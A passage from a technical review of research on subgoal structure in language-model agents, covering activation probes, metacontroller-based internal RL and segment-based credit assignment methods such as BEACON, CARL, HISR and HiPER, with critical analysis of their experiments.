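The controllers above depend on someone who knows the true subgoals. Kobayashi and colleagues removed this requirement with the metacontroller, a second network that produces its own controllers and decides when to change them. At every step of a recorded run, it works as follows:

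1. It reads the residual stream at the middle of the fixed base model and updates a running summary of what it has read so far.
2. During training, it also receives a summary of the whole run, including the steps still to come.
3. From these it proposes a code z̃ₜ, a list of eight numbers drawn at random from a distribution whose mean and spread it has calculated.
4. A switching unit outputs a number βₜ between 0 and 1. It sees the current activations, the running summary and the previous code, but not the future.
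5. The new code is a mixture of the proposal and the old code: zₜ = βₜz̃ₜ + (1 − βₜ)zₜ₋₁. If βₜ is 0, the old code stays in force. If βₜ is 1, the proposal replaces it.
6. A decoder turns zₜ into a matrix Uₜ, which changes the residual stream in the same way as the hand-chosen controllers.

During training, the metacontroller receives later steps of a run because the first steps often don't reveal the agent's goal. An agent heading for red may start the same way as one heading for green, and only later steps distinguish them. The switching unit can't use those later steps, since it must also work on new tasks as they unfold.

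Training minimises the following sum over all steps:

−log p(aₜ | observations so far, codes so far) + α · KL(proposal distribution ‖ standard normal distribution)

The first term is the error in predicting the expert's action. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the proposal departs from random noise, and so how much information it can carry. The metacontroller can avoid this second penalty at steps where it keeps the old code, because the content of an ignored proposal doesn't matter. A new code therefore helps only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. This makes α similar to the penalty per segment in the statistical methods, although nothing in the formula penalises switching directly. This trade-off differs from placing a boundary wherever an action is surprising.

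After training, βₜ stayed near 0 most of the time and jumped to near 1 when the expert changed subgoal. Kobayashi and colleagues call the resulting segmentation "essentially perfect". The published evidence is three example runs from each environment and a separate analysis in which they inspected the switching patterns by hand. They report no F1 or other boundary score, so readers can't compare the metacontroller's accuracy with that of the methods in earlier sections. The examples look convincing, but Kobayashi and colleagues had the true labels and could easily have scored all the runs.

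The codes themselves had a weaker effect. When the researchers inserted a "go to blue" code at step 30 of the ant's run, the ant reached blue 36% of the time, compared with 23% without the code. For a transition that never occurred in training, the rates were 24% with the code and 10% without it. Most attempts failed, though the test was hard because the codes came from randomly sampled runs in other layouts.

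The base model learned useful representations even from experts that sometimes moved at random, but the metacontroller found the subgoals more reliably the closer its training runs were to optimal. Recordings of language-model agents contain dead ends and repeated mistakes, so they would be much less favourable for training it.

### Learning with the discovered controllers

Kobayashi and colleagues next used the metacontroller to learn new tasks. They gave a reward of 1 for completing the whole sequence of subgoals and 0 otherwise. Choosing actions one at a time, the pretrained base model succeeded about once in a million attempts. Training it with a method similar to GRPO failed because there were almost no successes to learn from.

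Their alternative, internal RL, replaces the part of the metacontroller that proposes codes with a new policy that sees only the past, and keeps everything else fixed. The policy picks a code, and the base model acts under the resulting controller until the switching unit signals a change. The policy then picks again. In the ideal case where each code reliably leads to one of the four subgoals, random choices would get all six subgoals right about once in 4⁶ = 4,096 attempts, which is often enough to start learning.

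Having fewer decisions also makes credit assignment easier. For the simplest case, where the policy picks one code for the whole run, the paper compares two estimates of how to improve that choice:

- Learning from the individual actions: r · Σₜ ∇_z log π(aₜ | sₜ, z)
- Learning from the code: r · ε

Here r is the final reward, sₜ is the history up to step t, and ε is the random difference between the chosen code and the policy's average code. The first estimate collects noise from every action, so it gets less reliable as runs get longer. The noise in the second depends on the size of the code but not on the number of steps. An attempt with the ant can last 500 steps, so the first estimate can be much noisier than the second.

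Internal RL reached a high success rate in both environments. Four alternatives failed to learn within a million attempts:

- **Ordinary reinforcement learning on actions.** It started from the same pretrained model but found too few successes.
- **Forced switching at every step.** This version set βₜ to 1 throughout, both when training the metacontroller and afterwards. It had a fairly high success rate at the start but did not improve. Useful codes were enough for exploration, but without codes that lasted for many steps the policy couldn't work out which choices had mattered.
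- **Training the base model and metacontroller together.** In the grid both started from random weights. In the ant environment the base model started from its pretrained weights but could keep changing. Neither version learned the new task.
- **An adaptation of CompILE.** This older likelihood method read the raw observations instead of the base model's activations.

For most values of α, the jointly trained system switched once at the start of a run and never again. It therefore used one skill for the whole trajectory, which is the degenerate solution that pure likelihood methods allow. When the base model was kept fixed, the system switched at the true subgoal changes over a wide range of α. This suggests that training to predict actions had already organised the base model's activations by subgoal, and that further training on the combined objective undid that organisation.

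These results show that a network can learn subgoal structure from predicting actions alone. That structure was already present in the recordings, because the experts followed sequences of subgoals by design. The environments also suited the method, since the same few subgoals recurred in different orders. Most of a language model's training text was also written by people with aims, so language models might learn subgoal structure in a similar way, but Kobayashi and colleagues leave larger models and language-model reasoning to future work.

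### Plans in language models

There is some direct evidence that language models encode what they will do next, though mostly over short distances. Before testing couplets, Ma and Rui had three large models continue 1,200 passages from a general text collection and trained linear probes to predict the token a given number of places ahead. The probes got worse with distance, and at eight tokens they did no better at any layer than guessing from word frequency.

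In the couplets, the rhyming word also came about eight tokens after the line break on average, but the probes did far better there than on ordinary text. Language models therefore seem to encode distant words when the task constrains those words, but not routinely. Eight tokens is roughly the length of one household command, whereas a subgoal may cover hundreds of tokens. A model could still represent "clean the cup" for several turns without encoding any particular future word, so these results aren't evidence against subgoals.

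Plans are easier to study in agents, where the relevant future is a sequence of actions. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-OSS-20B to navigate a grid to a goal. The model saw the whole grid as text and reasoned before each move. The researchers trained a decoder to predict the next ten moves from the activations at three tokens, either just before or just after the reasoning.

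The best decoder predicted the first move correctly 41.5% of the time using activations from before the reasoning and 66.5% using activations from after it, compared with 25% for random guessing. Using the activations from before the reasoning, it predicted the first five moves all correctly in 7.3% of runs, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. These activations were also better than the later ones for predicting five or more moves.

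The main worry is that the decoder might solve the maze itself. Arghal and colleagues made it predict all ten moves at once, so that it couldn't build a route from its own earlier predictions. They also compared decoders with one, two and four layers. If the decoder were solving the maze, the four-layer version should have done best, but the two-layer version did best overall.

Random guessing is a weak baseline for longer plans, however, because real routes contain straight stretches. Suppose each move repeats the previous one 70% of the time and the first move is equally likely to go in any of the four directions. Guessing five moves to the right every time would then succeed in about 6% of runs, without any access to the model. A decoder that reads the text of the grid would be a fairer comparison. The task also had only one goal, so the original decoder recovered part of a route rather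 than a subgoal.

Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's activations with those from versions of the grid where the agent or the goal was in a different place. This patching changed the model's moves only when it covered all layers at once, and only at the tokens describing the grid or the token just before the answer. Patching a single layer at the tokens the probes read from had no effect on its moves.

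A later study, *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), also used GPT-OSS-20B in this kind of grid but added two subgoals, collecting a key and opening a door, which the agent had to complete before it could reach the goal. The sensible subgoal depends on whether the agent has the key and whether the door is open. In situations absent from their training data, linear probes decoded each of these facts with 100% accuracy before the model reasoned and about 89% accuracy afterwards.

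This is weak evidence of a represented subgoal. The prompt stated whether the model had the key, so the probe could succeed by recovering that fact from the text. The model also received no record of its earlier moves, so it would have had to work out any subgoal again at every step. The experiment therefore could not have detected a subgoal that persisted.

Okcu and colleagues also found that changing the model's written reasoning steered its choices more effectively than editing its activations. When they gave the model part of the reasoning from another decision and made it choose immediately, its choice tended to follow the transplanted text. Editing activations during reasoning gave only limited control. In agents that write out their thoughts, the current aim may be stored largely in the text.

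### Links between tool calls

Sun and Kazakov (2026) come closest to testing structure across turns. In *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, they studied how one action depends on another by recording Qwen3-32B as it handled customer requests for a simulated shop. The agent calls tools, and often uses the output of one call as input to a later one. For example, it may look up a customer's number and then use it to find an order. Sun and Kazakov linked two calls if a string of at least four characters from the first call's output appeared in the second call's input.

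A linear probe was trained on the activations at both calls to predict whether the calls were linked. The data contained 1,129 pairs of calls from 105 runs, and the probe was never tested on a run it had trained on. The table gives its AUROC (chance is 0.5) and the main controls.

| What the classifier reads | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Activations of Qwen3-32B | 0.869 |
| The same activations, trained on random labels (average) | 0.491 |
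| Activations of an untrained copy, plus the positions of the calls | 0.738 |
| Only the positions of the calls | 0.792 |
| Positions and tool names | 0.823 |
| Positions, tool names and overlapping text | 0.830 |

Most of the score can be reached without looking inside the model, because calls in this kind of work follow a routine and their positions alone allow a good guess. Using the activations adds 0.039 over the best text-based control, with a confidence interval that excludes zero. The gap over random labels is much larger, but it is weak evidence of what the model has learned.

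The probe did better on indirect links, where the first call feeds the second only through calls in between. It scored 0.986 on these, against 0.823 for positions, though Sun and Kazakov caution that the unlinked pairs in this test may have been easier to recognise. The probe also seems to respond to the pattern of links and not to particular values. Swapping one customer or order number for another barely changed the links it predicted, but replacing a tool's output with an empty result changed them considerably.

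For indirect links, the advantage over positions also appeared on two other task sets that required chains of calls. It disappeared on a set where the model wrote all its calls at once, in an order that already revealed the links.

Patching again failed to change behaviour. When Sun and Kazakov replaced the activations at an earlier call, the probe's reading at a later call shifted slightly, so the information does travel through the model, but the agent's next call never changed in either Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.3-70B.

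A link between calls also differs from a subgoal. An agent might look up a customer number once and use it for both a refund and a change of address, which links calls that serve different subgoals. It might also check two unrelated facts for the same refund, and those calls would have no link. The study does show that a language-model agent encodes relations that span several turns, which is a reason to expect it could encode a subgoal too.

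### Subgoals that last several turns

No published study seems to have probed a language-model agent for a subgoal that persists over turns. Several come close from different directions.

*Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) learned a set of internal states, without labels, from GPT-OSS-20B's activations while the model solved mathematics problems. The states stayed constant over many tokens and changed at meaningful points in the solution, whereas clusters of the raw activations changed erratically. The metacontroller gave a similar result, and both methods learn by prediction. The evidence is largely example solutions and their agreement with a chatbot's account of the same text. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) also models written reasoning as a sequence of lasting hidden states, with one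 step per sentence. Both papers cover only a single stretch of reasoning, with no feedback from an environment.

*When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) follows an agent over many steps as it keeps track of a hidden state of the task. It used Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, which wrote one action at a time and no reasoning, so they couldn't store information in their own text. A linear probe, checked against a random-label control, could read part of the hidden state before any training on the task. After training with PPO, the probe scored 0.30 to 0.43 above chance, about the same as before, so reinforcement learning had neither created nor removed the representation. If the same is true of subgoals, those in a trained agent may come mostly from the original language model.

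Behavioural evidence also suggests that some models lack a usable subgoal. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, tested fast models that pick an action from a list without writing any reasoning. Giving one of these models, JEV, the next subgoal raised its accuracy on ALFWorld by 16 percentage points, while giving it facts about the situation added at most 5. A model that already represented the right subgoal and acted on it should have gained little from being given it. The result doesn't distinguish a missing subgoal from one that the model encodes but fails to use.

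A proper test could use the two errands described earlier, washing a cup and sorting papers. The probe would have to identify the current errand at every turn, including turns where the latest observation fits both. It would also have to beat a classifier that reads the agent's entire history, since the last few actions are usually enough to identify the errand.

The intervention would copy activations from a run in which the agent is washing the cup into one in which it is sorting the papers. If the agent then went to the sink and carried on with the cup for several turns, this would show that the activations contain a subgoal that guides its behaviour. The researchers would first need to remove the agent's written thoughts, because otherwise the model could read "now I need to sort the papers" at the next turn and recover its old aim from the text.

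## Training on trajectories cut at milestones

Researchers can test boundaries without reading a model's activations by cutting training trajectories in different places, assigning credit separately within the pieces, and comparing the resulting agents. If all sets of cuts work equally well, the boundaries have no special importance for learning, but if one set works better, those points probably carry information about how actions lead to success. Wei's experiment with preference pairs did not include this comparison.

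*Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) made the comparison with BEACON, a training method that cuts trajectories at milestones and compares attempts piece by piece.

### How BEACON places its cuts

BEACON needs a milestone detector, a function Φ that takes an action and the states before and after it, and returns 1 if that step completed a subgoal and 0 otherwise. In ALFWorld, the detector matches patterns in the environment's replies, such as the message that the agent has picked up or heated an object. In WebShop, it checks for page changes that bring the agent closer to the right product. Someone who knows these two environments well has to write the rules for them. ScienceWorld already outputs a signal when a subgoal is completed, so the detector uses that signal.

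An attempt that reaches K milestones has K + 1 segments, the last containing everything after the final milestone. In the cup run, the milestones come at turns 5, 8 and 12, so BEACON would cut after turns 5 and 8, and the last segment would be empty because the run ends at turn 12.

The method rests on an assumption that Wang and colleagues call the milestone Markov property:

P(later segments | s, earlier segments) ≈ P(later segments | s)

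where s is the state at the milestone. Once the agent holds the cup, what happens next should depend on that state and not on how the agent found the cup.

According to the paper's appendix, this holds only approximately when resources carry over between segments, as with a limit on how much the agent can hold, or when efficiency affects later success, as with a time limit. The paper's own ALFWorld experiments have a time limit, since attempts stop after 30 turns. An agent that needs 25 turns to find the cup has five left to clean it and put it away, which took seven in the example.

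An agent's memory can also break the assumption if s describes only the environment. In a task with two objects, for example, an agent that noticed the second while searching for the first can go straight back to it. If s includes the agent's full history, the assumption is true by definition, because s already contains the earlier segments.

### Credit within segments and across attempts

Every turn t in a segment that ends at a milestone earns the reward

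r_t = R · γ^(t_k − t)

where t_k is the turn of the milestone, R is a fixed amount and γ is 0.95. Turns after the last milestone earn nothing. With R = 1, the five turns of the search for the cup earn 0.81, 0.86, 0.90, 0.95 and 1.

An attempt that found the cup but later failed also receives these rewards, whereas GRPO would treat it as a complete failure. During GRPO training on ALFWorld, 39–47% of attempts reached at least one milestone but failed the task.

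BEACON then adds two advantages together. The trajectory-level advantage is the ordinary GRPO score. The segment-level advantage is

Aˢᵉᵍ = r_t − (average reward per turn in segment k)

where the average covers all attempts that reached milestone k, with equal weight for each attempt. Suppose a second attempt found a cup in two turns and earned 0.95 and 1. The two attempts average 0.905 and 0.975 per turn, so the baseline is 0.94. In the slower attempt, the first turn scores −0.13 and taking the cup scores +0.06. These numbers stay the same if either attempt later goes wrong, so a late mistake doesn't lower the segment-level score of a good start.

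Wang and colleagues also argue that these scores are statistically unrelated to later rewards. Their proof relies on the milestone assumption, but it also requires the attempts to reach the milestone in much the same state, which the detector doesn't guarantee.

The rewards inside a segment are crude because they depend only on how many turns remain before the milestone, not on what the agent did. In the last segment of the cup run, the failed attempt to put the cup into a closed cabinet gets a reward of 0.90, more than the 0.86 for the necessary walk to that cabinet one turn earlier.

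### True, missing and random cuts

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, with either all the correct milestones, only half of them, or five arbitrary positions treated as milestones. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Cuts | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| True milestones | 91.4 | 75.6 |
| Half of the milestones dropped | 82.8 | 68.3 |
| Random positions | 74.2 | 57.6 |
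| None (GRPO) | 72.8 | 56.8 |

BEACON gained 18.6 points over GRPO on ALFWorld. Cutting trajectories at random preserved only 1.4 points of that gain, while using half of the true milestones preserved 10. The pattern on WebShop is similar. Wang and colleagues conclude that most of the gain comes from structure in the task and very little from simply dividing trajectories.

They used one random seed and 128 evaluation samples, so the 17.2-point gap between true and random cuts on ALFWorld amounts to about 22 more successes. *TRIAGE* (2026), a study of a different training method, repeated its ALFWorld training ten times per setting and found standard deviations of roughly one to three points. The 17.2-point gap is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the 1.4-point gap between random cuts and no cuts could easily be.

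Another variant makes the WebShop results harder to trust. With γ set to 1, every turn in a completed segment earns R, which is also the average that BEACON subtracts. The segment-level advantage is then zero everywhere, and the published formula reduces to GRPO. This variant scored close to GRPO on ALFWorld (71.8% against 72.8%) but well above it on WebShop (64.1% against 56.8%). Either the code differs from the formula, or two runs of the same method can differ by seven points on WebShop. A difference of that size wouldn't explain the 18-point gap between cutting at true milestones and cutting at random, but it could explain the 7.3-point gap between using all the milestones and using half of them.

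Wang and colleagues also report that BEACON helps most on long tasks. They grouped the ALFWorld tasks by the number of steps in the best solution:

| Steps in the best solution | GRPO | GiGPO | BEACON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 | 76.7 | 90.7 | 96.8 |
| 5 to 7 | 73.9 | 84.3 | 87.0 |
| More than 7 | 53.5 | 79.5 | 92.9 |

The gain over GRPO is largest on long tasks (39 points), but it is smaller on medium tasks (13 points) than on short ones (20 points). With a 7-billion-parameter model, the gain rises with task length, from 11 points on short tasks to 15 on medium and 25 on long ones.

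However, every method in the paper has identical figures for long tasks and two-object tasks. The long group therefore seems to consist only of two-object tasks, perhaps 20 of the 128 samples, so the effect of length can't be separated from that of a second object.

Results also vary erratically between task types. On cleaning tasks like the cup example, BEACON scored 86.7%, slightly above GRPO's 84.5% but below GiGPO's 91.8%. On heating tasks, which have almost the same sequence of milestones, BEACON scored 100% and GRPO 78.2%. If milestones accounted for all of BEACON's gain over GRPO, the gains on the two task types should have been about equal.

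### What random cuts change besides position

Random cuts in BEACON also change which turn earns the most reward. With true milestones, that turn achieved something, such as picking up the cup, but with random cuts it may be one in which the agent opened an empty drawer. Every attempt also counts as having reached all five false milestones, even if it made no progress.

The method also no longer compares equivalent segments across attempts. The first segment of one attempt might end with the cup in the agent's hand, while the first segment of another ends in the middle of the search. The number of cuts differs too, since the cup task has only three milestones. The fall from 91.4% to 74.2% reflects the combined effect of all these changes.

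BEACON's ablations don't show how much of the gain comes from the position of the cuts and how much from the extra information in the rewards. A cleaner experiment would keep the rewards at the true milestones and move only the cuts. Another would add milestone rewards to GRPO without any cuts, but the ablations include neither experiment.

Even a clean result would be stronger evidence of subgoal structure in the task than in the agent's behaviour, because the detector would make the same kind of cuts in a random agent's successful run. BEACON can also help an agent that starts with very little organised behaviour, such as the 1.5B model, which solved 4.1% of the ALFWorld tasks before training.

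BEACON's success suggests, indirectly, that overlap between subgoals is not a serious problem in these tasks. If agents constantly prepared for later subgoals while working on the current one, crediting each segment separately would penalise useful preparation, and training would probably suffer. Overlap might still be a problem in coding, since ALFWorld gives an agent little it could usefully prepare.

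### Moving the cuts but not the reward

Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask*, came closer to isolating the effect of position. They used a method called CARL to train models to answer questions with a search engine or a calculator. CARL cuts each attempt when the agent finishes a query, finishes summarising the result, or gives its answer. At each cut, a critic estimates the probability V that the final answer will be correct. Each segment's advantage is the change in V from its start to its end, except that the last segment uses the actual reward R instead of V at its end.

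Suppose the value estimate V is 0.4 at the start, rises to 0.7 after a good search and falls to 0.5 after a poor summary, and the final answer is wrong, so R = 0. The three segments score +0.3, −0.2 and −0.5, which add up to −0.4, or R minus the starting V. This total is the same wherever the cuts fall, so moving a cut redistributes credit without adding a reward for reaching the cut.

Kumar and colleagues compared three ways of placing cuts, using a 3-billion-parameter model. Each used the same number of cuts, the same final reward, a separately trained critic and three seeds. Average accuracy over five benchmarks was 48.0% with cuts at tool use, 43.6% with cuts at line breaks and 42.2% with cuts at random positions. A version that assigned credit token by token scored 40.4%. As with BEACON, random cuts did only slightly better than no segments, but here extra reward can't explain why better-placed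 cuts did better than random ones.

The experiment shows that the position of a cut matters for credit assignment, but not that a boundary between subgoals is better than one between two turns that serve the same subgoal. CARL's segments are a query, a summary and an answer, each about as long as a single turn. Many of its random cuts would also fall in the middle of a sentence, and the critic may simply be less accurate on incomplete text.

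Tool calls are not always good places to cut. *GEAR* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) starts a segment where the model diverges from a copy of itself that has seen the correct answer, and ends it where the model becomes much less certain of its next token. Training with these segments gave 73.9% accuracy on held-out mathematics problems. Cutting at tool calls gave 68.2%, almost the same as GRPO's 67.6%.

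Li and colleagues infer that external boundaries often don't match the structure of the model's reasoning. But every token in one of their segments gets its weight from the segment's first token. Cutting at tool calls therefore lets one token set the weight for a long stretch of text, which could hurt training even if the cuts were in sensible places. They also didn't match the number of cuts across the segmentations they compared.

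*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a related experiment on ALFWorld that kept the amounts of credit the same and changed only which steps received them. The method scores how critical each step is, based on a negative log-likelihood. With a 1.5B model, success was 96.88%. Assigning the same scores to randomly chosen steps reduced it to 88.54%, not far above the 85.94% from whole-attempt credit alone. This is good evidence that it matters which steps receive credit, but the experiment did not vary the boundaries between segments.

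### Segments chosen by a language model

Milestone detectors require rules for each environment, and a language model can divide trajectories without them. HiPER has the acting agent state its own subgoals, whereas Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HISR*, gave the job to an outside model, GPT-4o. Their method works as follows:

1. A 3-billion-parameter model learns from expert demonstrations and then makes ten attempts at each training task.
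2. GPT-4o divides each attempt into consecutive segments.
3. A reward model learns to give each segment a number so that the numbers add up to the attempt's final outcome.
4. A second model, which can see what happened later, estimates how likely each action was in hindsight. Actions that look more likely in hindsight than they did to the agent count as important.
5. The method multiplies each segment's reward by its importance and trains the agent with PPO on the result, plus a small reward for valid actions.

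The prompt for GPT-4o has a large effect on granularity. It includes the instruction "Prefer more segments with fewer turns each" and a request for at least four segments in household tasks whenever possible. In one of the paper's examples, the agent takes seven turns to clean a bowl and put it in the fridge. Milestones would divide this run into three segments, ending when the agent takes the bowl, cleans it and puts it away. GPT-4o used the same boundaries but added one after the first turn, which it labelled as interpreting the task. The extra boundary brings the total to four segments, the requested minimum, so it may come from the prompt rather than from anything the agent did.

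HISR reached 83.6% on ALFWorld, compared with 79.1% for the best earlier method, which rewards single turns. On VirtualHome, another household simulation, the figures were 59.1% and 53.4%, and on WebShop they were 69.1% and 64.1%.

Little of this improvement comes from the segments. When Lu and colleagues replaced segment rewards with turn rewards and kept the hindsight step, success fell only to 82.1% on ALFWorld and 57.9% on VirtualHome, equivalent to two fewer tasks out of 134 and three fewer out of 247. On WebShop, GPT-4o classified 89.3% of the attempts as needing no division, so the final method used turn rewards there and its gain did not come from segments. Lu and colleagues also didn't test other boundaries, such as random cuts or those produced by prompting for longer segments, so their results can't show whether GPT-4o put the boundaries in useful places.

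*TRIAGE* also uses the word "segment", but each of its segments is a single action. A language model reads up to five steps before and after the action, without being told whether the attempt succeeded, and assigns one of four roles. The role determines a bonus or penalty c:

| Role | Example | c |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive progress | taking the target object | 1 |
| Useful exploration | opening a container for the first time | 0.5 |
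| No progress | a harmless repeated click | −0.1 |
| Regression | buying the wrong item | −0.5 |

The action's advantage is its GRPO score plus λc, with λ set to 0.2 or 0.4. For a 7-billion-parameter model, this raised the success rate from 79.6% to 87.5% on ALFWorld and from 70.1% to 77.2% on WebShop, averaged over ten runs. GiGPO, which needs no judge, did about as well on ALFWorld (87.8%) and reached 74.3% on WebShop.

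The quality of the labels made a large difference. When the same judge model had to answer without reasoning first, success fell to 76.8% on ALFWorld and 65.4% on WebShop, both below GRPO. That judge was particularly bad at finding harmful actions in successful attempts. Replacing the roles with a progress score from −1 to 1 gave 84.8% on ALFWorld and 72.1% on WebShop, better than GRPO but worse than using roles.

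*TRIAGE* treats every action as its own segment, so it has no segmenter to remove or randomise. Merging neighbouring actions with the same role wouldn't produce subgoals, because roles, like phase labels, describe the kind of action, not its aim.

*Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) compares a language model's choices of segment with random ones. The model, acting as a judge, picks a segment of up to four turns from a successful attempt. The method restores the environment to its state just before the segment and makes eight fresh attempts from there, then does the same from the state just after it. The segment's credit is the second success rate minus the first, and the method adds it to the GRPO score only if it is positive.

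With GPT-5.4-mini as the judge, a 4-billion-parameter model succeeded on 98.3% of ALFWorld tasks and 47.9% of WebShop tasks, compared with 94.0% and 42.4% with random segments, and 93.8% and 45.7% with GRPO. On a question-answering task, 62.5% of the judge's segments improved the chance of success, compared with 19.5% of the random ones. A language model can therefore find turns that deserve extra credit without a list of milestones. But the judge's segments on the question-answering task averaged only 1.18 turns, because the prompt asked for the shortest useful stretch. Jung and colleagues were looking for decisive actions, most of which would lie inside a subgoal segment or at its end.

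## Training agents to state and keep subgoals

BEACON and CARL divide an attempt into segments by fixed rules, and other methods have an outside model divide it. In an explicit hierarchy, the agent sets the segment boundaries itself as it works. HiPER requires the agent to declare at every turn whether it is keeping its subgoal, and trains that decision along with the action. Peng and colleagues had noticed segments in flat agents' successful runs, and they designed HiPER to make those segments explicit.

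Training experiments can test whether stating a subgoal helps an agent and whether the agent keeps the subgoals it states, even though segments required by the format are not implicit structure.

### Three decisions at every turn

A HiPER agent writes three fields at each turn, always in this order:

1. SWITCH or KEEP
2. the subgoal, which it copies word for word after KEEP and writes afresh after SWITCH
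3. one action from the list of permitted actions

The prompt describes a subgoal as a small objective that usually takes a few actions, and excludes the whole task and single actions. In one published run, the agent has to cool a cup and put it in a cabinet. It starts with the subgoal "find and cool a cup" and keeps it for three more turns while it searches the countertops and takes the cup. It switches to "cool the cup and put it in a cabinet" at turn 5, and to "put the cooled cup in cabinet" at turn 7.

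Both switches come directly after a milestone, but the subgoals overlap. The first subgoal included cooling the cup, and the agent abandoned that subgoal before cooling anything. In the published WebShop run, the first subgoal repeats almost the whole shopping request, and the agent switches only once after that, to a reworded version of the same subgoal. An agent can therefore declare a new subgoal without changing its aim.

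One language model makes all three decisions, so the probability of its output is a product of three factors:

π(q, g, a | s, g′) = π(q | s, g′) × π(g | s)^q × π(a | s, g)

Here s is the state, g′ is the previous subgoal, g is the current subgoal and a is the action. The switch decision q is 1 for SWITCH and 0 for KEEP. After KEEP, the middle factor equals 1 because the agent copies the previous subgoal.

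This is close to an agent with options. The subgoal selects a policy, and the probability of SWITCH serves as the termination condition. The main difference is that the subgoals are free text, so nobody has to list the options in advance.

### Credit for actions, subgoals and switches

HiPER trains a critic with two outputs. V_plan(s) is the expected total future reward when the agent is about to write a new subgoal in state s. V_act(s, g) is the same expectation when the agent is pursuing subgoal g in state s.

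For an action at turn t, the calculation starts from the difference between what the critic expected before the action and what it expects afterwards:

δ_t = r_t + γ · V_next − V_act(s_t, g)

where r_t is the reward at that turn and γ is the discount factor, which reduces the weight of later rewards. V_next is the critic's value for the following turn. Inside a segment this is V_act, and on the segment's last turn it is V_plan. The action's advantage adds up these differences to the end of the segment:

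A_act(t) = δ_t + γλ · δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² · δ_{t+2} + …

The trace parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the later differences get. PPO usually estimates advantages the same way, but its sum runs to the end of the trajectory.

For a subgoal, HiPER treats the whole segment as one long step. If segment k lasts D turns, earns a discounted reward R_k and leads from state s to state s′, then

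Δ_k = R_k + γᴰ · V_plan(s′) − V_plan(s)

A_plan(k) = Δ_k + γᴰλ · A_plan(k + 1)

The advantage of a switch decision compares the value of choosing a new subgoal with the value of carrying on with the old one:

A_switch = (q − β) · [V_plan(s) − V_act(s, g′)]

where β is the probability the agent gave to SWITCH.

Suppose success earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, with no discounting and both trace parameters (for actions and for subgoals) set to 1. In the first segment of the 12-turn cup-cleaning example, the critic estimates the value of the current state under "find a cup" at 0.5, and the value at the next boundary, with the cup in hand, at 0.7. The differences in between cancel out, so the action's credit is 0.7 − 0.5 = +0.2 whether the run later succeeds or fails. A flat estimate with the same starting value gives 1 − 0.5 = +0.5 after a success and 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 after a failure.

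If 70% of runs succeed from that boundary, the flat estimate also averages +0.2, but estimates from individual runs vary around that average with a standard deviation of 0.46. HiPER removes this variation by relying on the critic's value estimate at the boundary. If the true value there were only 0.3, HiPER would still assign every such action +0.2 instead of the correct −0.2 until the critic had learned from the outcomes of the runs.

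Suppose the agent holds the cup, a new subgoal is worth 0.7, continuing "find a cup" is worth 0.4, and the agent chooses SWITCH with probability 0.25. SWITCH then scores 0.75 × 0.3 = +0.225, and KEEP scores −0.25 × 0.3 = −0.075.

The first subgoal is less protected from later mistakes than the actions are. With the trace parameter at 1, its advantage is the final reward minus V_plan at the start, so a mistake in the last segment still lowers that advantage.

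Peng and colleagues prove that HiPER's estimates of action advantages have no higher variance than flat estimates. The theorem assumes that the critic's values are exact, that all trace parameters equal 1, and that both estimates use runs from the same agent in the HiPER format. It covers the action advantage at a single turn, not the subgoal or switch advantages. The training runs used a learned critic and trace parameters of 0.95.

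The proof also does not depend on the content of the subgoals or where the boundaries fall. It would hold for an agent that switched at random between meaningless subgoals, so the theorem explains how boundaries can reduce noise but is not evidence that the agent has found good ones.

### HiPER's results and what produced them

The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three seeds. Peng and colleagues took the GiGPO figures, and the PPO and GRPO figures for WebShop, from Feng and colleagues' paper.

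| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 68.2 | 82.8 | 51.5 | 68.7 |
| GRPO | 71.1 | 85.4 | 56.8 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO | 86.7 | 90.8 | 67.4 | 75.2 |
| HiPER | 95.3 | 97.4 | 71.4 | 83.3 |

HiPER has the highest score in every column. Its lead is least certain on WebShop with the smaller model, where it beats GiGPO by 4 points but its score has a standard deviation of 9 points across seeds. On ALFWorld with the smaller model, HiPER's largest gains over GiGPO were on tasks that involve examining an object under a lamp (91.7% against 67.5%), cooling an object (96.7% against 79.8%) and moving two objects (91.3% against 76.4%). HiPER also learned faster, with the 7B model passing 80% on ALFWorld after about 50 training steps, compared with about 140 for PPO and GRPO.

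To separate the format from the advantage estimates, Peng and colleagues gave the HiPER prompt to the other methods and left their training rules alone. These are the ALFWorld results for the 1.5B model:

| Method | Ordinary format | HiPER format |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 8.3 | 2.9 |
| PPO | 68.2 | 81.3 |
| GRPO | 71.1 | 69.8 |
| GiGPO | 86.7 | 91.1 |
| HiPER | – | 95.3 |

The format alone hurts the untrained model, possibly because a model this small struggles to follow the instructions. After training, the format helps PPO a lot and GiGPO somewhat, but leaves GRPO's results about the same. Peng and colleagues conclude in their project summary that planning is insufficient if learning remains flat. The GRPO result fits that conclusion, but PPO gained 13 points from the format even though its credit assignment was entirely flat.

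It isn't clear that stating subgoals caused PPO's gain. The ordinary prompt tells the agent to reason step by step, while the HiPER prompt has no field for reasoning. The HiPER prompt also carries the subgoal forward to the next turn, whereas the ordinary one carries forward only recent observations and actions. PPO may have benefited from keeping a note between turns, whatever the note contained. An agent that could carry forward a free-text note, without SWITCH or KEEP, would be a useful control.

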